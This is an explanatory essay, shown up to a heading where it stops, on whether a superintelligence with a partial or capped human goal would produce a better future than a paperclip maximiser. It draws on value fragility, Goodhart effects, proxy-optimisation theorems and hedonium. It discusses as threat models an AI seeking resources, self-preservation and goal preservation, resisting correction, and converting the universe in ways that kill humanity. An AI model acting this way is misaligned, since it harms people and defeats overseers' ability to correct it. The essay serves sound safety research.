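# Would a superintelligence pursuing a limited human value be better than one pursuing an arbitrary goal?

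## The kinds of limited goal and how outcomes are compared

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, including planning and inventing technology. The term applies whatever the machine's goal is. Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a superintelligence whose top goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. This paperclip maximiser became the standard example of an AI with an arbitrary goal, meaning one with no intended relation to anything humans value. Much work on AI safety is about how to avoid that outcome and instead build a superintelligence that pursues everything humans care about. A superintelligence with a limited goal falls between these two cases. It pursues only part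 of what humans care about, or pursues it only up to a point.

Suppose one superintelligence fills the reachable universe with paperclips and another fills it with ornamental gardens. The gardens seem better, since most people like gardens a little and hardly anyone cares about paperclips for their own sake. But it is hard to say how much better, because nobody is left to enjoy the gardens, and a person who learned that one or the other was about to replace humanity might not care much which. Bostrom's 2003 paper also describes a subtler failure than paperclips, a "false utopia" that people today might judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

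### Agents and their goals

Both machines are optimisers, agents that choose whichever available action they estimate will best achieve their goal. Theorists usually model an optimiser with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, and the agent prefers gambles with a higher expected number. For example, an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips prefers an even chance of ten paperclips or none (five on average) to a certain four. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adopts this model and points out that it doesn't restrict what the agent's goal can be, since any ranking of outcomes fits it. The model is still a substantive assumption about how the agent reasons, and Tarsney is sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must satisfy it.

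An agent's utility function describes its final goals, the things it values for their own sake. Instrumental goals are means to those ends, such as the paperclip maximiser's goals of acquiring steel and electricity and staying in operation. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, argues that a utility function contains information that an agent's beliefs do not, so two machines could agree on every fact about the world while one prefers a civilisation of diverse and mostly happy minds and the other prefers paperclips.

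Value loading means giving an AI a chosen goal as its own final goal, and it can fail even when that goal is a single human value. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines a programmer who wants the AI to promote happiness and must ultimately define the word using mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. Today's developers train their systems instead of writing goals by hand, but training can also instill the wrong goal. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI learns from pictures of happy, smiling people that its trainers have labelled as good. At first it makes people smile, but once it can build with molecules, it covers the universe in tiny smiley faces. The trainers wanted happiness, but the AI's goal doesn't include it, so the AI isn't pursuing even part of what they wanted.

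Two of Bostrom's theses explain why the choice of final goal matters so much. The first, the orthogonality thesis from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning. A machine could excel at all three and still have calculating the decimals of pi as its only final goal. The thesis covers only which combinations are possible, not how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal.

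The other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unaltered, better technology and more resources. Resources matter most for the comparison between gardens and paperclips. Once a machine can build self-replicating space probes, a single successful launch could eventually give it a large part of the observable universe, so expansion is worthwhile even if the machine values the extra matter only slightly. Humans are in the way of such an expansion and are made of usable matter.

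Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models, because they absorb human values from human text along with human knowledge. Heylighen also argues that an intelligence without values to determine what is relevant would have too many possibilities to search. This leaves Bostrom's claim about which minds are possible mostly intact, but it affects which minds people are likely to build. If Heylighen is right about how models acquire values, a pure paperclip goal is less likely and a goal with some human content is more likely, so limited goals would be the more realistic concern.

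Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power helps with many goals but denies this shows that agents will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even if certain of getting away with it. Tarsney finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The garden and paperclip machines are assumed to be such agents, so Thorstad's doubts bear less on what they do than on whether anything like them will exist. The bank example still applies to them in that what an agent does with power depends on everything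 it values. Even a minor concern for people might change an agent's behaviour a great deal or not at all, depending on how that concern enters the goal.

### Partial, capped and small-share goals

A partial goal contains some of the things humans value and omits the rest. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an extreme case. A superintelligence has every human value except a preference for novelty, and it steers towards a future in which the same "best" day repeats for ever. They do not expect this to happen, since engineers skilled enough to give an AI every human value but novelty could almost surely keep it from acting until they had finished. The garden machine also has a partial goal, but one that omits far more. Neither machine has any reason to stop, so even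 a goal that omits most of what matters can still call for using every star within reach.

A capped goal can be fully achieved with a finite amount of something. "Make one million paperclips" is capped and has no human content. A capped goal could also include everything humans care about. For example, a machine might aim only to give each person now alive a life that is excellent in all those respects. A cap on the goal does not automatically cap the machine's activity. Bostrom notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that a machine built to make 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to repeatedly check that it had made 32, as long as nothing else it could do had higher expected utility.

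An AI with a small-share goal cares about humans but devotes only a small fraction of its resources to them. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI with millions or billions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want". It spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on that preference. The human part of such a goal can still include everything humans value, such as novelty and friendship. It also need not be capped, because the resources spent on it could keep growing as long as the AI's total resources do.

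Yudkowsky and Soares stress that loading some human values into a machine (a partial goal) is different from loading all of them at a low weight (a small share). People who hope that a superintelligence would be "partly aligned" often have the small share in mind, when the evidence supports, at best, only the partial goal. Suppose an AI divides its resources between paperclips, with a weight of 0.999999, and people, with a weight of 0.000001, and its utility from each rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. The AI does best by dividing its resources in proportion to the weights, so people get a millionth of everything. But if an AI has a partial goal that leaves out novelty, its utility function has no term for novelty, so it has no reason to spend anything on variety, however much of everything else it accumulates.

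The same arithmetic shows that an AI that gives human values a low weight may not give people even a small share of resources. If utility rises linearly with the resources spent on each goal, the AI spends everything on whichever goal yields more utility per unit, so a weight of one millionth will normally get people nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that preferences inside one mind stay separate. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to edit them, much as people who love nature might remove its more agonising parasites if they could.

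### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

We can rank gardens above paperclips without knowing how much better they are. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought define a scale for measuring such differences. They assign 0 to extinction, which means that the human population falls to zero and nothing of moral value succeeds it. They assign 1 to the best feasible future, one about as good as things could realistically go, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of the possibilities.

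We can use gambles to assign values between 0 (extinction) and 1 (the best feasible future). For example, a superintelligence might leave humanity safe and comfortable on Earth and keep everything else. To value that future, we compare the certainty of it with a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. The gamble is better if *p* is close to 1, and the certain future is better if *p* is close to 0. At some probability in between, the two are equally good. If that probability is 30%, the future is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. This means only that the future is as good as the gamble with a 30% chance of the best outcome, not that its people are 30% as happy or as numerous as they could be.

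Some futures are worse than extinction, so their values are below 0. We can also use a gamble to set these values. If equal chances of a bad future and the best feasible one are exactly as good as certain extinction, the bad future is worth −1, since 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0. Values can also be much lower than −1. For illustration, MacAskill and Moorhouse include a moral view on which the worst feasible future is worth −10,000. On that view, a gamble that gives about a one in ten thousand chance of the worst future, and otherwise the best, is only as good as extinction.

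The paperclip universe scores 0 if it contains nothing that matters morally. The score is higher or lower if the factories use minds that can suffer or enjoy themselves, or if the AI's own life has value.

Each score depends on a moral view that can compare every pair of prospects consistently, which some serious views cannot do. Even among the views that can, the scores differ enormously. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live freely and happily, on Earth or beyond it, with little suffering and no war. In their illustrative figures, it is worth 0.8 on two views that put a ceiling on how much good there can be, and 0.0001 on a view without a ceiling, because a civilisation of that size leaves nearly all of the universe unused. They call views that count few futures as close to the best "fussy", and views that count many "easygoing".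 Limited goals raise the same kind of disagreement. A universe of hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources, might score close to 1 if pleasure is all that matters and close to 0 if it is not. The score of the universe without novelty depends on value fragility, the claim that slightly different values, when strongly optimised, lead to outcomes of very different worth.

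### Better, and good enough

The ranking question is whether a limited goal leads to a higher value on this scale than an arbitrary goal does. The acceptability question is whether that value is high enough to settle for. Someone could agree that a future worth 0.000001 is better than one worth 0 and still regard both as disasters.

The ranking of bad outcomes can affect the expected value of trying to build a superintelligence with human values. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of loading human values in full, for an outcome worth 1. If every failure produces something like paperclips, worth 0, the attempt has an expected value of 0.1. If failures instead produce limited goals worth 0.05 each, the expected value is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, which is 45% higher. But if the limited goals turn out slightly worse than extinction, at −0.2, the expected value is 0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.08,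 which is worse than if every failure produced paperclips.

People who agree about what would happen can still disagree about whether it would be acceptable. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that Earth's descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so even a billionth share for humans would be 20 galaxies. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that if a superintelligence's benefits were vast enough, a tiny share would guarantee a person a very long and very good life, and someone who cares mainly about the people now alive could find that quite satisfactory. On the view that value is proportional to resources, a billionth share is worth at most 0.000000001. Yudkowsky and Soares take the second view. They doubt that an AI would keep happy humans in a "terrarium" at all, and they would call it a cosmic-scale tragedy if one did.

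Whether a limited goal is good enough also depends on the alternatives. MacAskill's view in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* is roughly that humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving the century, but that if it does, it should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. By that estimate, a limited goal worth 0.2 would lose four fifths of the possible value but still do better than humanity should expect if it survives.

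## Why losing one part of human value might lose nearly all of it

The example of a universe that repeats one best day forever comes from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which also gave value fragility its name. Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morality reliably and in detail. A partial goal inherits only part of human morality, so if Yudkowsky is right, a superintelligence could have nearly every human value and still produce a future about as bad as one full of paperclips.

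The essay is short and leaves much of its support to Yudkowsky's other posts, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans value many different things, and for several of these, losing just that one would make the future worthless or nearly so.
2. Valuable things come about only if some agent that values them acts to create them.
3. Most possible minds do not share these human values, and a mind that lacks one has no reason to acquire it.
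4. So if the agent that shapes the future lacks even one of the crucial values, the future will be worthless or nearly so.

The claim about possible minds is close to the orthogonality thesis. The claim that good things need an agent who wants them is plausible when an optimiser is using every available resource for something else, although a few good things might still appear as by-products. The argument depends mostly on the claim that some values are so important that losing one ruins the rest. Yudkowsky supports this claim with three thought experiments, each removing one value from an almost complete set.

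### Boredom, contact with reality and consciousness

Yudkowsky first imagines a mind that has human values except for boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind would repeat its single best experience endlessly.

Another mind has the full range of human feelings but no concern for whether they match reality. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, when none of this has happened. Yudkowsky compares it to an experience machine, a hypothetical device from philosophy that gives its user a perfect but simulated life.

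The last value deleted is concern for conscious experience. The resulting agent makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is not sure that such an agent is possible, but thinks that a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist.

The case without consciousness is the most convincing example of a total loss. If nothing can be good unless it is good for someone, then removing consciousness removes the other goods too. The other two futures still contain minds that feel wonderful, which many people value. Joe Carlsmith, in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), reports that a decent number of people, including several of his friends, endorse a future of endlessly repeated bliss or of ideal experiences inside a machine. Even someone who thinks these people are badly mistaken could doubt that such futures are worth no more than paperclips.

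Carlsmith also reports the researcher Katja Grace's objection that these are rather specific ways for values to be "slightly different". Each deletion removes a value entirely. A mind that cared about novelty 10% less than most people do would presumably not replay one experience forever. Whether a change counts as small also depends on how one measures it. Deleting one line from a thousand-line list of values changes the list only slightly, but it may completely change which future ranks highest.

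Yudkowsky concedes part of this in the essay, which claims only that there is more than one value whose deletion alone would be fatal, not that deleting any value would be. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky seems to go further elsewhere, expecting the value an AI creates to fall rapidly as random errors are introduced into an exact description of worthwhile happiness. That claim is about errors in specifying a concept, and the three deletions do not support it. Grace's objection is therefore a good one for an AI that has all the human values in slightly wrong proportions, but it is much weaker for partial goals, which leave out whole values.

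### Whether a capable mind would want novelty anyway

Some readers will doubt that a superintelligence could lack boredom. Boredom presumably evolved because it was useful, so perhaps any mind without it would lose out to others.

Yudkowsky replies with the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. An agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs has to spend some of its time trying them out (exploration) and can spend the rest on the best one it has found (exploitation). For example, suppose a machine has a million days and a hundred ways to spend each of them. It could spend 10,000 days trying every option a hundred times, then repeat the best one for the remaining 99% of its time. The machine would explore as much as it needs to without valuing variety for its own sake. On this account, the human kind of boredom, a desire for steady novelty for its own sake, is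 a peculiarity of human evolution.

This seems right about novelty as a final value. A superintelligence would still do a great deal of science and engineering as a means to its other goals, at least until further research was no longer worth the resources it used, so its universe might contain much knowledge. If Heylighen is right, an AI might also learn to value novelty from human text. That would make it less likely that novelty would be missing from the AI's values, but it would not improve the future that would result if it were missing.

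The machine also would not notice that its goal was mistaken and correct it. It would judge any proposed change by the goal it already has, and the endless replay fully achieves that goal.

### Extremal Goodhart

The three deletions concern particular values, but a more general argument for fragility would apply to almost any error in a goal. It starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people start aiming at it. Test scores, for instance, are a fair guide to how much students have learned until schools begin teaching to the test. Extremal Goodhart is the version in which a correlation that held in ordinary cases breaks down at extreme values.

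Carlsmith reconstructs the argument as follows. Suppose a slightly wrong utility function agrees fairly well with the true one about the outcomes people ordinarily choose between. A superintelligence searches much harder, and over a far larger space of outcomes, where the two functions are no longer correlated. The highest possible score on the wrong function is then no evidence of an outcome's true value, so our best estimate of that value is the average over the whole space. Since a randomly chosen arrangement of matter and energy is almost worthless, we should expect the outcome the superintelligence picks to be almost worthless too.

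Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander to show how values that usually agree can lead to very different outcomes. Alexander compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it makes no difference which line a passenger takes. After that, the Red Line ends in Richmond and the Green Line ends in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarian and religious morality both recommend giving to charity. In Alexander's examples, taking utilitarianism to the limit might mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while taking religious morality to the limit might mean having everyone sing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

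Carlsmith thinks the argument is not airtight and that its defenders need to explain much more fully when and why the correlation fails. As it stands, the argument also sets no minimum for how different two sets of values must be, so it would seem to apply to differences between humans as well.

The correlation between a partial goal and true value can't vanish completely, because the goal is part of true value. Suppose that true value is the sum of pleasure, novelty, knowledge and friendship, and that a machine maximises pleasure alone. When pleasure is at its maximum, one of the four terms is as high as it can go. The tiny smiley faces are different because smiles are not part of happiness, so the connection between the two can disappear altogether at the extreme.

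The comparison with a random outcome therefore seems to underestimate how much we would get of the value that a partial goal includes, but it may overestimate how much we would get of the values it leaves out. A machine that can turn any resource into pleasure has a reason to take resources away from friendship and knowledge, which could leave less of them than chance would.

### What happens to the values a goal leaves out

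Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by L numerical attributes, which stand for the different things a human cares about. The human's utility is a continuous function that rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute has a minimum value. Because resources are limited, the attributes must also satisfy a cost constraint, and beyond some point more of one means less of another. A robot is given a proxy utility function that depends on fewer than L of the attributes and rises with each of those. The robot then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

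Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. Suppose the proxy includes happiness but not friendship, and friendship is still above its minimum. The robot could then reduce friendship a little and use the freed resources to increase happiness, which would raise its proxy, so the world has not yet reached the robot's best state.

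Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this need not be a bad result, since it depends on how much the omitted attributes matter and how low their floors are. Their main theorem identifies when it is very bad. The condition is that, ignoring the floors, the feasible states at or above any given level of utility form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. If the condition holds, then for any level of utility, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility down to that level or below it, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Conversely, if every incomplete proxy has this effect, the condition must hold.

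Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. As the robot increases happiness by reducing friendship, each further unit of happiness adds less to human utility relative to the friendship lost. Eventually the trade does more harm than good, but the robot continues because its proxy does not include friendship.

How much value is lost depends heavily on how far the neglected attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content to users. It has four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being), human utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. In their simulation, optimising any two of the four eventually causes a net loss. If no attribute could fall below zero, the losses would be serious but nowhere near total. The best possible state would have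 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. A system that maximised the sum of revenue and engagement would reach about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, or 71% of the best. A system that maximised revenue alone would reach 10, or half of the best.

Zero seems the natural minimum for novelty, knowledge and friendship, since a universe cannot contain less than none of them. But suffering can take comfort far below zero, so the catastrophic version of the theorem fits a goal that omits freedom from suffering better than one that omits novelty.

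The result also depends on the omitted attributes competing with the others for resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that somehow keeps every omitted attribute at its current level. With a suitable proxy, every gain for this robot is also a gain for the human.

The paper doesn't compare a partial goal with an arbitrary one, but we can extend its model to do so. A paperclip machine has a goal that includes none of the L attributes, so by the same reasoning it drives them all to their floors. A happiness machine pushes happiness as high as possible and drives the other attributes to their floors. Human utility in this model rises whenever any attribute rises, so the happiness machine's universe must be better, however low the floors are. Under the same assumptions, then, a partial goal is disastrous compared with the present but better than paperclips.

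This extension has two weak points. First, the paperclip machine would not really drive every attribute to its minimum, because an empty universe contains no suffering and keeping it that way takes no resources. A happiness machine that ignored the suffering it caused might do worse. Second, the extension assumes that extra happiness always adds to the value of the world, even without friendship, knowledge or novelty. Someone who finds Yudkowsky's deletions convincing would deny that.

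### Later formal work

Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) argues that the compactness condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm unless the things people value can fall to low levels. In Neth's example, people care about happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can fall below zero. Utility is x + y, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a utility of 6.64. A machine that maximises happiness alone reaches a utility of about 4.25, all of it from happiness. That is slightly better than a world that started with 2 of each (a utility of 4), but considerably worse than one that started with 3 of each (a utility of 6).

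Neth therefore distinguishes the loss relative to the best possible state from the loss relative to the status quo. A machine that cared about neither happiness nor beauty would end up with none of either, and a utility of 0. If we treat that as equivalent to extinction, then on a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future, the happiness machine's universe is worth 4.25/6.64, or 0.64. The same outcome can be much worse than the best possible one, better or worse than today, and much better than what a machine with an arbitrary goal would produce.

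Compactness is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and optimising a proxy can clearly do harm even with such a limit. Neth suggests two replacements. The first, "Minimal Balance", is that every best possible state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. If so, a machine with an incomplete goal never reaches a best possible state. The second, "Actual Balance", is that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present. If so, the machine eventually makes the world worse than it is now. Neth finds both conditions plausible. A person who thinks that only pleasure matters would reject both for a machine that maximises pleasure, so we can't use them to settle whether that machine has left out anything important.

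Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a goal can lead to very bad outcomes even if it includes everything humans care about. They study proxies that rise with all the attributes humans value but trade them off at different rates than humans do. For example, a restaurant manager might train an AI to care about both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. Some goals that reward both would still lead it to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. More generally, consider the states in which no attribute can be increased without reducing another. If humans place a very low value on even one of these states, some proxy with all the right attributes will lead an AI to aim for it.

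In a different model, Cross and colleagues allow the AI's values to differ noticeably from human values in only a tiny fraction of possible states. However tiny the fraction, some goal that meets this condition still leads to the worst possible outcome. The proof constructs such a goal by adjusting human values, including by adding a narrow spike at the worst state, so that the AI ranks this state above all others. They illustrate a simpler version of the problem with a railway junction that has four possible settings. The AI agrees with humans about three of them but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide.

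These results strengthen the case for fragility, since they apply even to goals that are nearly right. But they show only that catastrophic goals exist, and Cross and colleagues do not estimate how likely training is to produce one. They call the goal with the spike "not particularly natural", and they expect that under a strict enough test most natural goals would be well aligned.

Adding a small extra value to a goal can also do great damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a theorem about an example in which an agent can either stay at an instrumental goal or try to reach the final goal it serves. If the reward function gives even slight credit for the instrumental goal, the agent earns the most reward by staying there. A person who came to value money a little for its own sake and never spent it would be making a similar mistake.

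*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closest to comparing an imperfect goal with an arbitrary one. It considers a very capable agent that maximises a reward function, such as a neural network with random settings, that contains no information about what the agent's designers want. The paper takes the value of the result to be close to zero. It compares this with a robot that acts in complete ignorance, falls over and lies on the floor, leaving the world about as good as it was. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the near-zero value of the first case and the value of the world the robot leaves.

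Marklund and colleagues then prove a lower limit on how much information about human preferences a goal must contain for a capable agent to stay above the threshold. The limit is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes on the list. The list has to be long because any particular outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable. They suggest that for an AI that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of entries.

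This is a strong result about avoiding catastrophe, but it is a weaker argument against the idea that a partial goal beats an arbitrary one. The required information shrinks towards zero as the threshold approaches the lowest value the theorem allows, which is just above what an arbitrary goal achieves. So a goal with only a little information about human values could do somewhat better than an arbitrary one without contradicting the theorem. Marklund and colleagues also assume that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about the others. They relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but the groups remain independent of one another. If pleasure is one of the things humans value, "more pleasure is better" is informative about an enormous number of outcomes and takes only a few words to state.

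### Fragile outcomes and difficult alignment

Value fragility is a separate claim from the difficulty of alignment, though people sometimes cite the first as a reason to believe the second. Fragility is how much worse the future gets if someone changes the goal and leaves everything else the same. Human values could be very fragile and still easy to give an AI, if training reliably transferred all of them, or robust and still hard to give an AI, if developers had almost no control over what goals their systems ended up with.

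How much is lost to a flawed goal also depends on the system pursuing it. The same goal could ruin the future if an unopposed maximiser had it, yet do only modest harm in a system that optimises weakly or that people can correct. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a goal with very little information about human preferences can lead to better results than having no information, provided the agent's optimisation is limited enough. People who seem to disagree about whether value is fragile may therefore disagree about what sort of AI will exist. The garden and paperclip machines are unopposed maximisers, so the fragility of outcomes is what matters for them.

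### Sums and products

The theorems don't settle how much happiness is worth when everything else is gone, because that depends on how different goods combine. In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many factors, so that a single bad factor can spoil a future that is excellent in every other way. Their examples of possible flaws include a civilisation much smaller than it could have been, mistreatment of digital minds and a mistaken theory of well-being. Multiplication is the natural choice for some of these. If total well-being is what matters, the value of the future is the number of beings multiplied by their average well-being. A population a thousandth of the size it could have been then loses 99.9% of the value, unless its members are better off because there are fewer of them.

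Suppose that the value of the future is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor then averages 0.5, so the expected value of the future is 2⁻ᴺ. With five factors this is 1/32, or about 0.03, and the chance that the product reaches even 0.5 is roughly one in 1,300. A future that scores 0.8 on all five factors is worth only 0.33. If we took the average of the five factors instead, the expected value would be 0.5, and half of all futures would be worth at least that much.

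The expected value of 0.03 assumes that the five factors are independent, but a civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be more likely to get the other factors right. In the extreme case where all five factors are always equal, the expected value rises to 1/6, or about 0.17. Some of the flaws that MacAskill and Moorhouse list are flaws on one moral view but not on a rival one. For example, they imagine a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. That future loses almost all its value on one theory of well-being and may be close to ideal on another, so no single view would multiply all the factors on the list.

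A superintelligence with a partial goal pushes the values in that goal towards 1 and, if Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is a good guide, the rest towards their minimums, so the factors are not random draws. Suppose the best feasible future scores 1 on each of pleasure, novelty, knowledge and friendship. A machine that maximises only pleasure might produce a future that scores 1 on pleasure and 0 on the other three. The table shows what this future is worth under three ways of combining the scores. The middle column averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result, which suits the view that the goods strengthen one another but each is worth something alone.

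| Future | Equally weighted sum | Square-root average, squared | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four goods at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pleasure at 1, the others at 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.24 | 0.001 |
| Pleasure at 1, the others at 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Paperclips | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A future with only pleasure is worth 0.25 under the sum and 0 under the product, while a future of paperclips is worth 0 under both. So two people who agree on every fact about the pleasure universe, and on which things matter, can still disagree about whether it is better than paperclips.

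Different goods may also combine in different ways. Consciousness seems to multiply the value of other goods, since it is hard to see what friendship or discovery would be worth if nobody experienced anything. Friendship and knowledge look more like goods that add to the total, because a happy life with few friends still seems worth living. If so, Yudkowsky's universe without consciousness is worth as little as one full of paperclips, and his universe without contact with reality is worth more.

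Unless pleasure has most of the weight, all three columns support Yudkowsky's claim that a partial goal loses most of what the future could have been. The pleasure universe is no better than one of paperclips only if the goods multiply and the missing ones score exactly zero. Even a tenth of each of the possible novelty, knowledge and friendship would raise the product to 0.001, which is terrible but better than nothing. An optimiser might well leave no friendship at all. A score of exactly zero for novelty is harder to justify, because even someone who thinks that exact repetitions of a happy day add no value has to count the first one.

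## A universe of pleasure compared with a universe of paperclips

Hedonium is matter that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. Shulman (2012) introduced the word in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, and called the equivalent for pain dolorium. A universe of hedonium is a hard test for the claim that a partial goal is better than an arbitrary one, because it would contain an enormous amount of something nearly everyone values and perhaps nothing else that anyone values.

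Shulman argued that hedonium and dolorium could make almost everything else irrelevant to hedonistic utilitarians, who judge a future by its total pleasure minus its total pain. Life on Earth uses very little of the available energy. All its plants together capture less than a trillionth of the Sun's output of about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If a civilisation spread through the galaxy and devoted even a modest share of its resources to hedonium, the pleasures of every human and animal on Earth would add almost nothing to the total.

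### What an efficient optimiser would build

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains why an AI whose only final goal is pleasure would probably leave out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require. For example, it might simulate only the brain's reward circuitry, without memory, sensory perception, language or executive function (the ability to plan and control one's actions). The resulting hedonium would probably not contain people, even simulated ones. The AI might also model the reward circuitry coarsely instead of neuron by neuron, look up the results of common computations instead of repeating them, and have many minds share most of their machinery. Each saving would free resources for more pleasure. Bostrom thinks it is unclear how desirable the result would be.

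A mind like this could not look forward to the next moment or notice that it was the same as the last, so it could not get bored. It would have no friends and know nothing. The comparison with paperclips is clearest if we assume that the mind's pleasure is real and that nobody in the paperclip universe feels anything. The first assumption depends on the AI having the right definition of pleasure.

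Humanity probably dies in both universes. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014) quotes Bostrom's point that human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so an AI that converted the universe into hedonium would be likely to kill us all. Since the paperclip machine does the same, which universe is better depends on what replaces us, not on the loss of humanity.

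### If pleasure is the only good

Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it, into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known early utilitarian, measured the value of a pleasure mainly by how long it lasts and how intense it is. If Bentham was right, and the value of a future is the total well-being in it, then the AI's goal would leave out nothing that matters, and hedonium would be the best feasible future almost by definition. On a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future, hedonium would score about 1 and paperclips would score 0.

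Critics regard this as a reason to doubt Bentham. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a soul in heaven choosing between a very fulfilling human life of 80 years and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels a faint pleasure and can live for as long as the soul likes. If the human life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains one, the oyster's total overtakes the human's after 80,000 years, and Bentham would have to recommend any oyster life longer than that. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. Hedonium is much like the oyster, except that its pleasure is intense.

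John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this conclusion without giving up hedonism. He argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as in duration and intensity, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare is worth more than any amount of basic animal pleasure. Hedonium made of reward circuitry without language or memory cannot read Shakespeare. If its pleasure counts as the basic kind, a universe of hedonium is worth less than one evening spent reading *Hamlet*, and its score is close to 0. A long-standing objection is that Mill's view is no longer really hedonism, since something other than pleasantness, such as nobility, seems to make the higher pleasures better.

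Even on Mill's view, hedonium is worth more than paperclips. Someone who would never swap a human life for an oyster's might still prefer the oyster's life to no life.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine is a more serious problem for hedonists. The machine stimulates a person's brain so that they seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while their body floats in a tank. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) points out that hedonists must say plugging in would make your life go better, as long as it felt better. Most people dislike the idea, mainly because they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. The Institute asks readers to imagine that they are the last person alive, so that plugging in wouldn't mean abandoning anyone. Hedonists often reply that people may dislike the idea only because they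 are attached to the lives they already have or fear that the machine will break down.

Hedonium offers much less than Nozick's experience machine. The machine's user at least seems to write a novel or make a friend, but a bare reward circuit doesn't have even the illusion of doing so. Anyone who refuses the machine because it offers only experiences should therefore think even less of hedonium. Some people who would accept the machine for its rich simulated life might also reject hedonium.

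But Nozick asks whether the experience machine is better than real life. To compare hedonium with paperclips, we should ask whether the machine is better than no life at all. Presumably few people who would refuse to give up their real friends for the machine would rather die than plug in. The thought experiment is therefore good evidence that hedonium is worse than the best feasible future, but very weak evidence that it is no better than paperclips.

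### If well-being is getting what one wants

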